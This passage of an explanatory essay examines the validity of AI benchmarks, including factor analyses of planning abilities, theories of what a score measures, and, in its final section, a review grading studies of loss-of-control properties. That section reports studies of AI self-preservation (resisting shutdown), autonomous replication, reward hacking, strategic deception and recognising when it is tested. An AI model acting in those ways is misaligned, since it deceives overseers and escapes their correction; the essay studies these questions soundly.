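Lower AIC and BIC values are better. The paper reports both but doesn't give the *n* it used for BIC. We can calculate *n* because BIC minus AIC equals *d*(ln *n* − 2), where *d* is the number of parameters. The one-ability model has 1,089 parameters, a BIC of 21,459.5 and an AIC of 21,244.7. The difference is 214.8, so ln *n* is about 2.197 and *n* is 9.

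Nine is the number of language models in the original analysis, according to the paper's appendix. But each was tested under three conditions, and the statistical model treats these as 27 test-takers. Together they gave 28,080 answers. Changing *n* reverses the result:

| What counts as one observation | *n* | BIC prefers | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model | 9 | Two abilities | 52 |
| A language model under one condition | 27 | One ability | 1,145 |
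| A single answer | 28,080 | One ability | 8,710 |

BIC already prefers one ability at *n* = 10. The choice of two therefore depends on the smallest of the three possible counts.

The two-ability model still has the better AIC, which doesn't depend on *n*. However, AIC and BIC both assume that every parameter is free to fit the data. The team's method pulled the item difficulties towards the average for their subtask, so the parameter count overstates how flexible the models were. This also makes the one-ability model's better BIC less convincing.

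The third criterion, cross-validation, avoids this problem. The team hid a fifth of the answers at a time and predicted them from the rest. The average prediction error was 0.357 with one ability, 0.325 with two and 0.319 with four. Cross-validation therefore slightly favours four, but the paper doesn't report how much the error varied between rounds. Most of the improvement comes from adding the second ability. Accuracy on the hidden answers was 84.7% with one ability, 86.1% with two and 86.3% with four.

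Even this is a fairly easy test of prediction, because when the team hid a model's answer to an item under one condition, its answers to the same item under the other conditions could remain visible. Predicting how a new model would do is harder.

The comparison with compensatory models is also weaker evidence than the team suggests. Their compensatory model with two abilities did hardly better than a model with one, which they take as a sign that strength in one ability can't offset weakness in the other. But their formula adds the abilities with the same weights for every item, so an AI model with abilities of 3 and −2 gets exactly the same predictions as one with 1 and 0. The sum works as a single ability, so the two-ability model was bound to do no better. A fair comparison would let some items depend more on the first ability and others more on the second.

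The study still supports the finding that a single scale of ability and difficulty describes these models' answers worse than the alternatives do. The number two is a convenient summary. It may not apply to the strongest systems, because the largest model in the study has 27 billion parameters and the team tested no leading commercial models.

### Does the second ability deserve its name?

Statistics can show that scores on some items are correlated, but researchers have to decide what the items have in common. The Monash team tested their interpretation, structural enumeration, by giving Qwen3.5-27B a computed list of everything reachable from the starting position, which the model would otherwise have to work out itself. If the interpretation is right, the list should help on the structural subtasks and make little difference on the others.

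| Subtask | Reasoning only | With the full list | With review of its own failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact reachability | 56.9% | 70.0% | 63.1% |
| Landmarks | 53.8% | 52.3% | 65.4% |
| Action reachability | 6.9% | 10.0% | 7.7% |
| Applicability | 39.2% | 43.8% | 46.9% |
| Progression | 76.2% | 74.6% | 82.3% |
| Validation | 93.1% | 94.6% | 96.2% |

The list helped a lot with reachable facts. A false list of the same kind lowered accuracy on that subtask by 22.8 points, so the model was using the list's content. Gemma-4-12B showed the same pattern.

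The other two structural subtasks fit the name less well. The list didn't help with landmarks, but a general method in which the model reviewed its failures did. That method also raised the estimate of the second ability about as much as the list did, which contradicts the paper's claim that only changing who does the enumeration affects that ability.

Almost every model fails almost every item on action reachability, so scores are near zero and can't show whether larger models are improving. This floor effect may explain part of the flat trend in structural enumeration. The team acknowledges the effect, and also that the benchmark's division into subtasks may have helped produce the two abilities.

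The experiment is still a better check than naming abilities after looking at the results, because it tested a prediction that could fail, and the prediction did fail for landmarks.

### Why factors track model size

Operational reasoning rose so steeply with model size that the analysis may have measured size rather than an ability. Kearns examines this problem in a much larger collection of results, from 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of varied reasoning puzzles.

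Factor analysis looks for a few unobserved variables, called factors, that explain why many scores rise and fall together. For each model,

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

where *x* is its list of scores, *f* its values on the factors, *L* the strength of each factor's influence on each score, and *e* the error specific to each test.

Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so their scores on unrelated tests can correlate. Similarly, if someone tested children aged 5 to 15 in reading, arithmetic and long jump, all three results would correlate, and factor analysis could produce a "general ability" that was largely age. Cronbach and Meehl had the same worry about intelligence tests. They expected scores to rise with age, but thought an item that correlated at 0.95 with age in a primary school would be suspect.

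The scores in Kearns's data had an average correlation of 0.64. In an ordinary factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation the scores shared. Model size explained 47% of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns cites a 2024 study in which Ilić and Gignac found a similar factor in other benchmark results and called it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns argues that such a factor is best explained as a stand-in for model size.

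The factor reflects more than model size. Size explained less than half of the differences on the factor, and after Kearns controlled for size, the average correlation between subtasks was still 0.48. Models of the same size also differ in their training data and methods, and some are better at most of the subtasks. An ability linked to size can still be real, just as a child's reading ability is real even though it improves with age.

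### Separating size from capability

Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes size explicitly. In simplified form:

capability = *w* × log(size) + a remainder specific to the model

score = *L* × capability + error specific to the test

A model's size can influence each capability, as in the scaling laws AI companies use to predict performance. But two models of the same size can differ in capability, and a test can have quirks unrelated to any capability. Kearns also transforms the scores with a version of the guessing formula, because scores level off near the guessing rate and near 100% instead of rising in a straight line.

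| Model | Shares of the largest factors | AIC | RMSEA (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary factor model | 72%, 16% | Not comparable | 0.088 |
| With transformed scores | 41%, 37%, 14% | 222,038 | 0.062 |
| With transformed scores and size (structured capabilities) | 41%, 36%, 14% | 218,743 | 0.068 |

RMSEA measures how far the model is from reproducing the observed correlations. Adding size improved AIC and BIC but slightly worsened RMSEA and the other measures of absolute fit. All the models fit acceptably by the usual standards.

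The table doesn't support Kearns's claim that including size showed the dominant factor to be an illusion. That factor had already split into three in the second row, before size was included, so the transformation seems to have caused the split. Size also still explained between 38% and 55% of the differences on each of the three factors. The better AIC mainly shows that knowing a model's size helps predict its scores.

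A more practical check is whether the estimated capabilities predict new scores. Kearns left out one subtask at a time, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and used them to predict the best fifth of scores on the missing one. The structured model's average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for observational scaling laws (an earlier method that summarises the scores without allowing for test-specific error) and 3.56 for size alone.

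The structured model beat the earlier method on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.637, where values below 0.05 usually count as significant). That test seems to have treated the two sets of errors as unrelated, although they come from the same subtasks. A paired test on the published figures gives a *p* of about 0.18, which still isn't significant. About 70% of the gap in average error comes from one subtask, working out when a person could have been somewhere.

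Both methods clearly predict scores better than size alone, so scores on some tasks contain information about scores on others that size doesn't provide. There is no good evidence yet that the structured model extracts more of this information than the other method.

The 4,395 models are also less varied than their number suggests, since many open models are modified copies of others. Ilić and Gignac reduced 3,862 models from the same leaderboard to 591, partly to remove near-duplicates. Campbell and Fiske's objection also applies, because every subtask was multiple choice. A factor common to 19 multiple-choice tests could partly reflect skill at multiple choice, and analyzing those scores alone cannot rule this out. The same applies to the open-ended questions in ACPBench Hard.

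### The evidence for planning tests and novelty tests

| Kind of evidence | Planning tests | Novelty tests |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Strong for formal problems, where a validator applies exact rules. Weaker for everyday tasks, where reviewers have found faulty keys | Weak. Word-matching metrics leave out plot and ideas, and there is no agreed reference set |
| Convergent | Mixed. The same model can do well on competition tasks and badly on sliding tiles | Mixed. Professional writers' judgements agree modestly with n-gram novelty, while ordinary readers' ratings hardly agree with the Creativity Index |
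| Discriminant | Little. Most studies don't compare planning scores with measures of other abilities | Little. Ratings of novelty tend to move with raters' overall impression |
| Predictive | Limited. In live tests with agents, plan scores rose much more than task results | Limited. AI research ideas lost their lead in rated novelty once people had carried them out |
| Internal structure | One detailed analysis, of small open models | Some metrics score features such as plot and setting separately, but that doesn't show how many kinds of novelty there are |

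Planning tests most lack discriminant evidence. A planning score that rises between model generations may reflect better planning, or improvements in reading, formatting and accuracy that raise every score. To tell these apart, an evaluator would need to give the same models several planning tests and several tests of something else, in more than one format, and compare models of similar overall strength. Existing leaderboards contain some of the necessary scores, so this could require fairly little new testing.

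A more basic problem for novelty tests is whether a construct means the same thing for models as for people, which Ye and colleagues call construct equivalence. Evidence that a test works for people doesn't automatically transfer to models, as the Divergent Association Task showed, so evaluators have to collect new evidence for models.

Predictive evidence for novelty takes the most work to collect. In the study that followed research ideas through to finished papers, participants worked for more than 4,400 hours in total before anyone reviewed the results.

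## Does a benchmark score reveal an underlying capability?

Gemini 3.1 Pro found valid plans for 245 of 360 new planning tasks. Whether this shows a general ability to plan depends partly on further experiments and partly on what a score is taken to be. Some theorists treat a score only as the result of a procedure, while others treat it as the effect of a real property of the test-taker. Others ask only which claims or predictions a score supports, and sceptics doubt that any fixed test can represent a general ability.

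### Is planning just whatever the test measures?

The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that a concept is the set of operations people use to measure it, a position called operationalism. On this view, laying a ruler along a table and using light to find the distance to a star define two concepts that share the name "length", because they are different operations. By the same reasoning, Blocksworld and the 8-puzzle define two concepts, and it makes no sense to ask which of them measures "real" planning.

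Operationalism stops people from arguing about a word when they have just run different tests. But it implies that no test can mismeasure the concept it defines. Under operationalism, the Natural Plan item that accepts only one of six workable meeting times would define a kind of scheduling in which the other five are wrong. Critics could call that concept useless, but they couldn't say the item mismeasures scheduling, which is surely what is wrong with it.

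Many AI researchers work as if operationalism were true, though few defend it. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes computer scientists' approach to measurement as functionalist and best suited to things that are easy to count, such as correct exam answers. Social scientists focus more on whether a test captures the abstract concept that the count is meant to represent.

### Is there something there to measure?

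In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), the psychologists Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued the opposite, that a test is a valid measure of an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores.

Under this realist definition, a high correlation between a score and an ability isn't enough to show that the score measures the ability. Shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren because both increase with age, but teaching a child to read doesn't make their feet grow, so shoe size doesn't measure reading ability.

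Realists can test causes more directly in models than in people, because researchers can alter a model's internal representations and see whether its output changes. Hanna and Ameisen did this with "an accountant".

The main difficulty is that the attribute must exist. "Planning ability" may be a convenient name for several loosely related skills. If so, no single attribute causes planning scores, and no test of planning in general is valid, even one that has helped companies choose good models. A realist can accept this and look for narrower attributes, such as the ability to work out which actions are possible.

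The causal requirement may also be too permissive. Models that follow a required format better get higher planning scores, so by this requirement a planning test would also count as a valid test of formatting.

### Validating a claim instead of a test

The educational researcher Michael Kane proposed that people should validate a particular interpretation or use of a score, and not the test itself. They set out the steps from the score to the conclusion and check each one. For a planning benchmark, the steps might be:

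1. **Scoring:** the validator marks plans correctly.
2. **Generalisation:** the model would do about as well on other tasks of the same kind.
3. **Extrapolation:** a model that does well on formal tasks also plans warehouse deliveries well.
4. **Decision:** a company can use the model's delivery plans without checking them.

The test by Corrêa and colleagues provides strong evidence for the first step, reasonable evidence for the second if the new tasks come from the same eight domains, and almost none for the third. The main advantage of this approach is that a more limited claim needs less evidence. For example, someone who claims only that Gemini solves new tasks in those domains does not need to support the third step.

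Salaudeen and colleagues applied similar thinking to AI in *Measurement to Meaning* (2025). Their framework covers five kinds of validity, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), which adapts it. Besides construct and content validity, the framework includes external validity (whether the results hold in other settings), criterion validity (agreement with an established standard) and consequential validity (the effects of using the scores).

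A realist would object that an argument can persuade everybody and still be wrong. Nineteenth-century phrenologists had a detailed account of how bumps on the skull revealed character, and it convinced many educated people. Kane's approach protects against this only if somebody looks hard for evidence against each step, and the person making the argument often has a reason not to look.

### Does the score predict anything useful?

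A company choosing a model may not care what a benchmark score measures, as long as the score predicts how well the model will do the company's work. This predictive view avoids the argument over definitions, and anyone can check a prediction against results.

*Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) argues that benchmark scores often predict results on similar tests of the same task, so much so that a mismatch can be a sign of contamination. The paper expresses much more doubt about whether scores predict broader capabilities, even when evaluators combine many benchmarks. Caban cites Meimandi and colleagues' finding that what evaluations of AI agents measure doesn't support the productivity claims people base on them.

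A planning score might also predict practical success without planning having much to do with it. Suppose that, across many models, planning scores correlate at 0.60 with success on real projects. General test scores correlate at 0.80 with the planning scores and at 0.70 with project success. (These numbers are invented.) The correlation between planning and project success among models of equal general strength is then

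(0.60 − 0.80 × 0.70) / √((1 − 0.80²)(1 − 0.70²)) ≈ 0.09

The planning score would tell a company almost nothing that it couldn't learn from the general score.

The live tests by Sun and colleagues only partly check whether planning scores predict performance in practical work. Correcting the models' plans improved their results a little, but the tests covered only three models and used tasks from simulated environments. A better study would have several dozen models draw up real staff rosters or delivery schedules, then count how many a manager could use unchanged. It would also need each model's general test scores for the calculation above.

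Prediction can also fail when circumstances change. A score that predicts success because the test and the job both involve familiar problems may stop doing so when the job starts to involve unfamiliar ones. Knowing what causes the score helps people anticipate such failures, so even someone who cares only about prediction may need some of the realist's evidence.

### The museum of everything

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no dataset can stand for a general ability such as understanding language, because every dataset is limited and reflects the circumstances in which people made it. They compare general-purpose benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book. The museum is supposed to contain everything in the world, but its rooms are an arbitrary mixture, including one just for carrots, and a door marked "Everything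 Else" leads outside.

One of their two main cases is GLUE, a set of language tasks that researchers once treated as a measure of general language understanding. Its creators collected about 30 proposals for tasks from colleagues, then narrowed them down partly for practical reasons such as licensing and awkward formats. The other case is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. About 45% of the images in its 2011 version came from the United States and only about 1% from China.

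Raji and colleagues argue that adding more tasks wouldn't make a benchmark a complete test of broad abilities. They would reserve benchmarks for specific, practical tasks. To study broader abilities, they recommend methods such as analysing a system's errors, searching for inputs that make it fail, and removing components to see what each contributes.

A finite test can still support broader conclusions, though. A driving test covers only a few streets, but examiners can reasonably infer from it how someone will drive on others. It matters more whether anyone can define the full set of problems that the test samples. Blocksworld problems are exactly defined, and a program can generate as many new ones as an evaluator wants. No comparable definition covers everything that counts as planning, so the sceptics' argument is much stronger against claims about planning in general than against claims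 about Blocksworld.

### What a system knows and what it manages to do

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system knows or can do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. An English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows that the correct form is "swam". Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers neglect this distinction when they compare machines with people.

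He gives two examples of how to apply it. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed babies objects that seemed to float, the babies stared at them longer, which suggests they did expect unsupported objects to fall. Chimpanzees can't speak English, but that could be because of their vocal tracts. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some signs but never mastered the grammar, so his difficulty with language went beyond speech.

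Both patterns occur in tests of AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when the harness stopped discarding its reasoning, so the low score partly reflected a limit on performance. Gemini 2.5 Pro still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi when it had to write only a few moves at a time, so the length of the answer was not the main obstacle.

A model's defenders can blame every failure on performance rather than a lack of ability, so this kind of explanation should come with a test of whether removing the supposed obstacle improves the results. If it doesn't, the claim that the model has a hidden ability becomes less believable.

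### Scores that are too high, too low or both

A score can be too high because a system has found a shortcut. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, a newsletter article, describes a system that seemed to recognise skin cancer in photographs. It relied partly on whether the picture contained a ruler, since photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one.

Text has similar clues. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) reports that simple features can predict the answers to benchmark questions. (Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to the body language of the people around him.) McCoy and colleagues (2019) found that the language model BERT often relied on shared words to classify one sentence as following from another. It did much worse on sentence pairs for which this rule gave the wrong answer.

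Developers can also raise a score by choosing which model to submit. *The Benchmark Trap* quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying the Llama 4 team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. If so, no single model had all the abilities that the table of scores implied.

Scores can be too low for equally superficial reasons. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, cite a study in which GPT-4 seemed to get worse at programming after an update. The model had only changed how it formatted its code, and the scoring program couldn't process the new format. They also cite an experiment in which changing how text was split into tokens significantly improved language models' results on Chollet's grid puzzles.

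Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a model can really solve 60 of 100 problems. It loses 15 of these because of formatting, and gets 10 of the other 40 right from memory. Its score of 55 looks accurate, but 25 of the individual results misrepresent what the model can solve. If the evaluator fixes only the formatting, the score rises to 70, which is further from 60.

### What it takes to have a capability

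The philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose a definition of capability meant to avoid both overlooking a capability and wrongly attributing one. Their running example is a man called Kevin who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. Failing in a badly lit room doesn't prove that he lacks the ability. Reliable success under some conditions isn't enough to show that he has it, because he could succeed by memorising every vase in the test, or by rejecting the most damaged vases if those happen to be the forgeries.

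Harding and Sharadin say that a model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". By "tries" they mean that the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at the task. They don't claim that models have intentions.

One suggested test of whether a model is trying is to vary the question. If the model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?", the evaluator changes 23 to 24, and separately replaces the plus sign with "plus". If the model is adding, its answer should change only in the first case. If the prompt had included an instruction to say 57 whatever the question, changing the number would make no difference, and the original answer would be no evidence that the model could add.

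An evaluator could add a block to a Blocksworld problem so that the model's earlier plan no longer works, and separately list the original blocks in a different order. The model should produce a new plan after the first change. As Harding and Sharadin state the test, the model must produce the same output after the second. This is too strict for planning, because the model might find another plan that is just as good, so it would be better to accept any valid plan.

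The evaluator then discards the answers that fail the test. Suppose a model solves 82 of 100 problems, but ten of its correct plans are memorised, since it repeats them even after important changes to the problems. It also responds to ten other problems with the same refusal, regardless of their content. Discarding these 20 answers leaves 72 correct plans out of 80, or 90%. If only five answers had remained, even a perfect score on them would mean little, and Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions from such a narrow range.

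Helpful test conditions can contribute to a model's score. GPT-5-Thinking solved far more of the 8-puzzles when its prompt demonstrated a search method. The demonstration may have brought out an ability the model already had, or supplied part of the ability. Harding and Sharadin generally treat prompts and surrounding software as conditions of the test, but suggest counting very complex software as part of a new model.

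They also acknowledge that behaviour can't distinguish two abilities that always produce the same answers, and that researchers may sometimes need to look inside the model. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, so their test is hard to apply.

Novelty is even harder to measure. Harding and Sharadin say that a benchmark written in advance seems unable to test for things like new scientific or mathematical discoveries and beautiful poetry. The Erdős benchmark has since weakened the mathematical example, though it doesn't test how new the ideas in a proof are.

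### One planning result under six accounts

The six accounts lead to different conclusions about Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on the original planning tasks and the renamed ones.

| Account | Conclusion about Gemini | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Operationalism | It scored 68% on one procedure and 64% on another. "Planning" means nothing beyond these procedures | An exact record of the prompts, attempts and limits |
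| Realism | It may have an ability that causes it to produce valid plans, but the score doesn't identify that ability | Experiments that alter the suspected ability inside the model and change the quality of its plans |
| Kane's approach | It can solve many new tasks in these eight domains | Evidence for each broader claim, such as results from new domains described in ordinary language |
| Predictive view | The score is useful if it forecasts other results | Practical results from many models of similar general strength |
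| Scepticism | It is good at a defined set of formal tasks, which is not planning in general | Analysis of its errors, and tests designed for particular uses |
| Harding and Sharadin | It can probably solve tasks of this kind, since irrelevant changes to the names made little difference | Small changes that make its earlier plans fail, to see whether it finds new ones |

All six approaches are compatible with the modest claim that Gemini finds valid plans for many new formal tasks. They mainly disagree about what more it would take to say that Gemini "can plan". Kane's approach is probably the most practical for someone who has to report the result now, because it doesn't require deciding first whether planning is a single ability. A researcher who wants to know why the plans work also needs the realist's experiments.

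### Do human abilities carry over to models?

Many benchmarks come from tests for people, and those tests rely on facts about people that may not hold for models. An employer can infer a lot from an exam because people can't memorise every exam paper on the internet and because human skills tend to occur together. Somebody who passes a university maths exam can almost certainly add up a row of ones, but Firestone notes that machines which solve university-level problems can fail at that kind of sum.

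Evaluators who give models a test designed for people therefore have to establish anew which other abilities go with a high score in models. They also have to check whether high-scoring models differ from low-scoring ones in the same way that high-scoring people differ from low-scoring people.

The opposite mistake is to hold models to a standard that people don't meet. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses "anthropofabulation", the habit of comparing other minds with an exaggerated idea of human competence. An evaluator who treats a mistake in a 255-move solution as evidence that a model can't plan should first check how many people can write out all 255 moves correctly.

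Firestone recommends making such comparisons fairer by giving machines human limitations, giving people the machines' limitations, or adapting the task to each. In the Sokoban corridor test, for example, a tester could show people the corridor only as a row of characters and ask them to write the exact number of moves without marking the page. If they also miscounted, the models' errors would be weaker evidence of a difference between human and machine planning.

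In a 2025 paper cited by Uuk and colleagues, Summerfield and colleagues compare studies of "scheming" by AI systems with the ape-language studies of the 1970s. They argue that researchers in both fields risk seeing humanlike strategies in behaviour that has a simpler explanation.

### Grading the evidence on loss of control

In an October 2026 review, Uuk and colleagues examined how well 19 studies of properties that could help an AI system escape human control measure what they claim to. Some studies covered more than one property, so the review made 25 assessments. For each assessment, three of the researchers rated construct, content and external validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the final rating was usually the one the majority gave.

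If any of a study's three ratings was "insufficient", its evidence counted as "speculative". If none was insufficient and at least two were "reasonable", the evidence counted as "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", depending on the study's findings. The remaining studies counted as "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible". Uuk and colleagues then combined the studies of each property. Even weak opposing evidence ruled out a "highly" rating for the property, and evenly balanced evidence made it "speculative". For example, one strong study found against situational awareness, but two weaker ones found in its favour, so the property was rated only "weakly implausible". These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence and are not probabilities.

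| Property | Assessments | Overall rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (acting and pursuing goals independently) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Models completed tasks in narrow areas, mostly technical ones |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself and maintaining the copies) | 2 | Speculative | The two studies reached opposite conclusions |
| Goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a wrong goal that worked in training) | 1 | Weakly plausible | The behaviour might have been random or inconsistent |
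| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | The experiments may not reflect real situations |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training rewards behaviour) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Both studies found it, but under artificial conditions |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 | Weakly plausible | The models faced artificial crises and may have been playing a role |
| Situational awareness (using knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Memorisation could explain positive results, and the strongest study was negative |
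| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Several studies found it, but mostly after strong prompting |

Construct validity was "reasonable" in seven of the 25 assessments, warranted caution in 15 and was insufficient in three. One of the three insufficient ratings went to a study of whether models know when someone is testing them, because a model could recognise a public benchmark from its training data. In another study, scores for situational awareness correlated moderately with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so the two tests may partly measure the same thing. METR's original paper on time horizons, assessed as evidence of agency, was rated "proceed with caution" for all three kinds of validity.

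No study in the review had "reasonable" external validity. Uuk and colleagues point out that this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties, since no responsible researcher would let a model try to escape in the real world. Weak evidence therefore doesn't mean the risk is low. The review covers only models available up to mid-2025.

The same overall rating can rest on very different evidence. Goal misgeneralisation and strategic deception are rated the same, but the first rating is based on one study that may not have measured goal misgeneralisation at all, and the second on seven assessments. The ratings also depend on how strict the raters are. Stricter raters would move situational awareness from "weakly implausible" to "highly implausible", presumably because they would rate the positive studies as speculative, leaving none to offset the strongest negative study. More lenient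 raters would move it to "weakly plausible".

All three raters agreed on 60% of the individual ratings. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.24, partly because almost 79% of all ratings were "proceed with caution". A statistic less sensitive to this imbalance gave 0.67. The raters could also see assessments written by AI models, which Uuk and colleagues didn't strictly separate from the human scoring, so some of the agreement may have come from these assessments.
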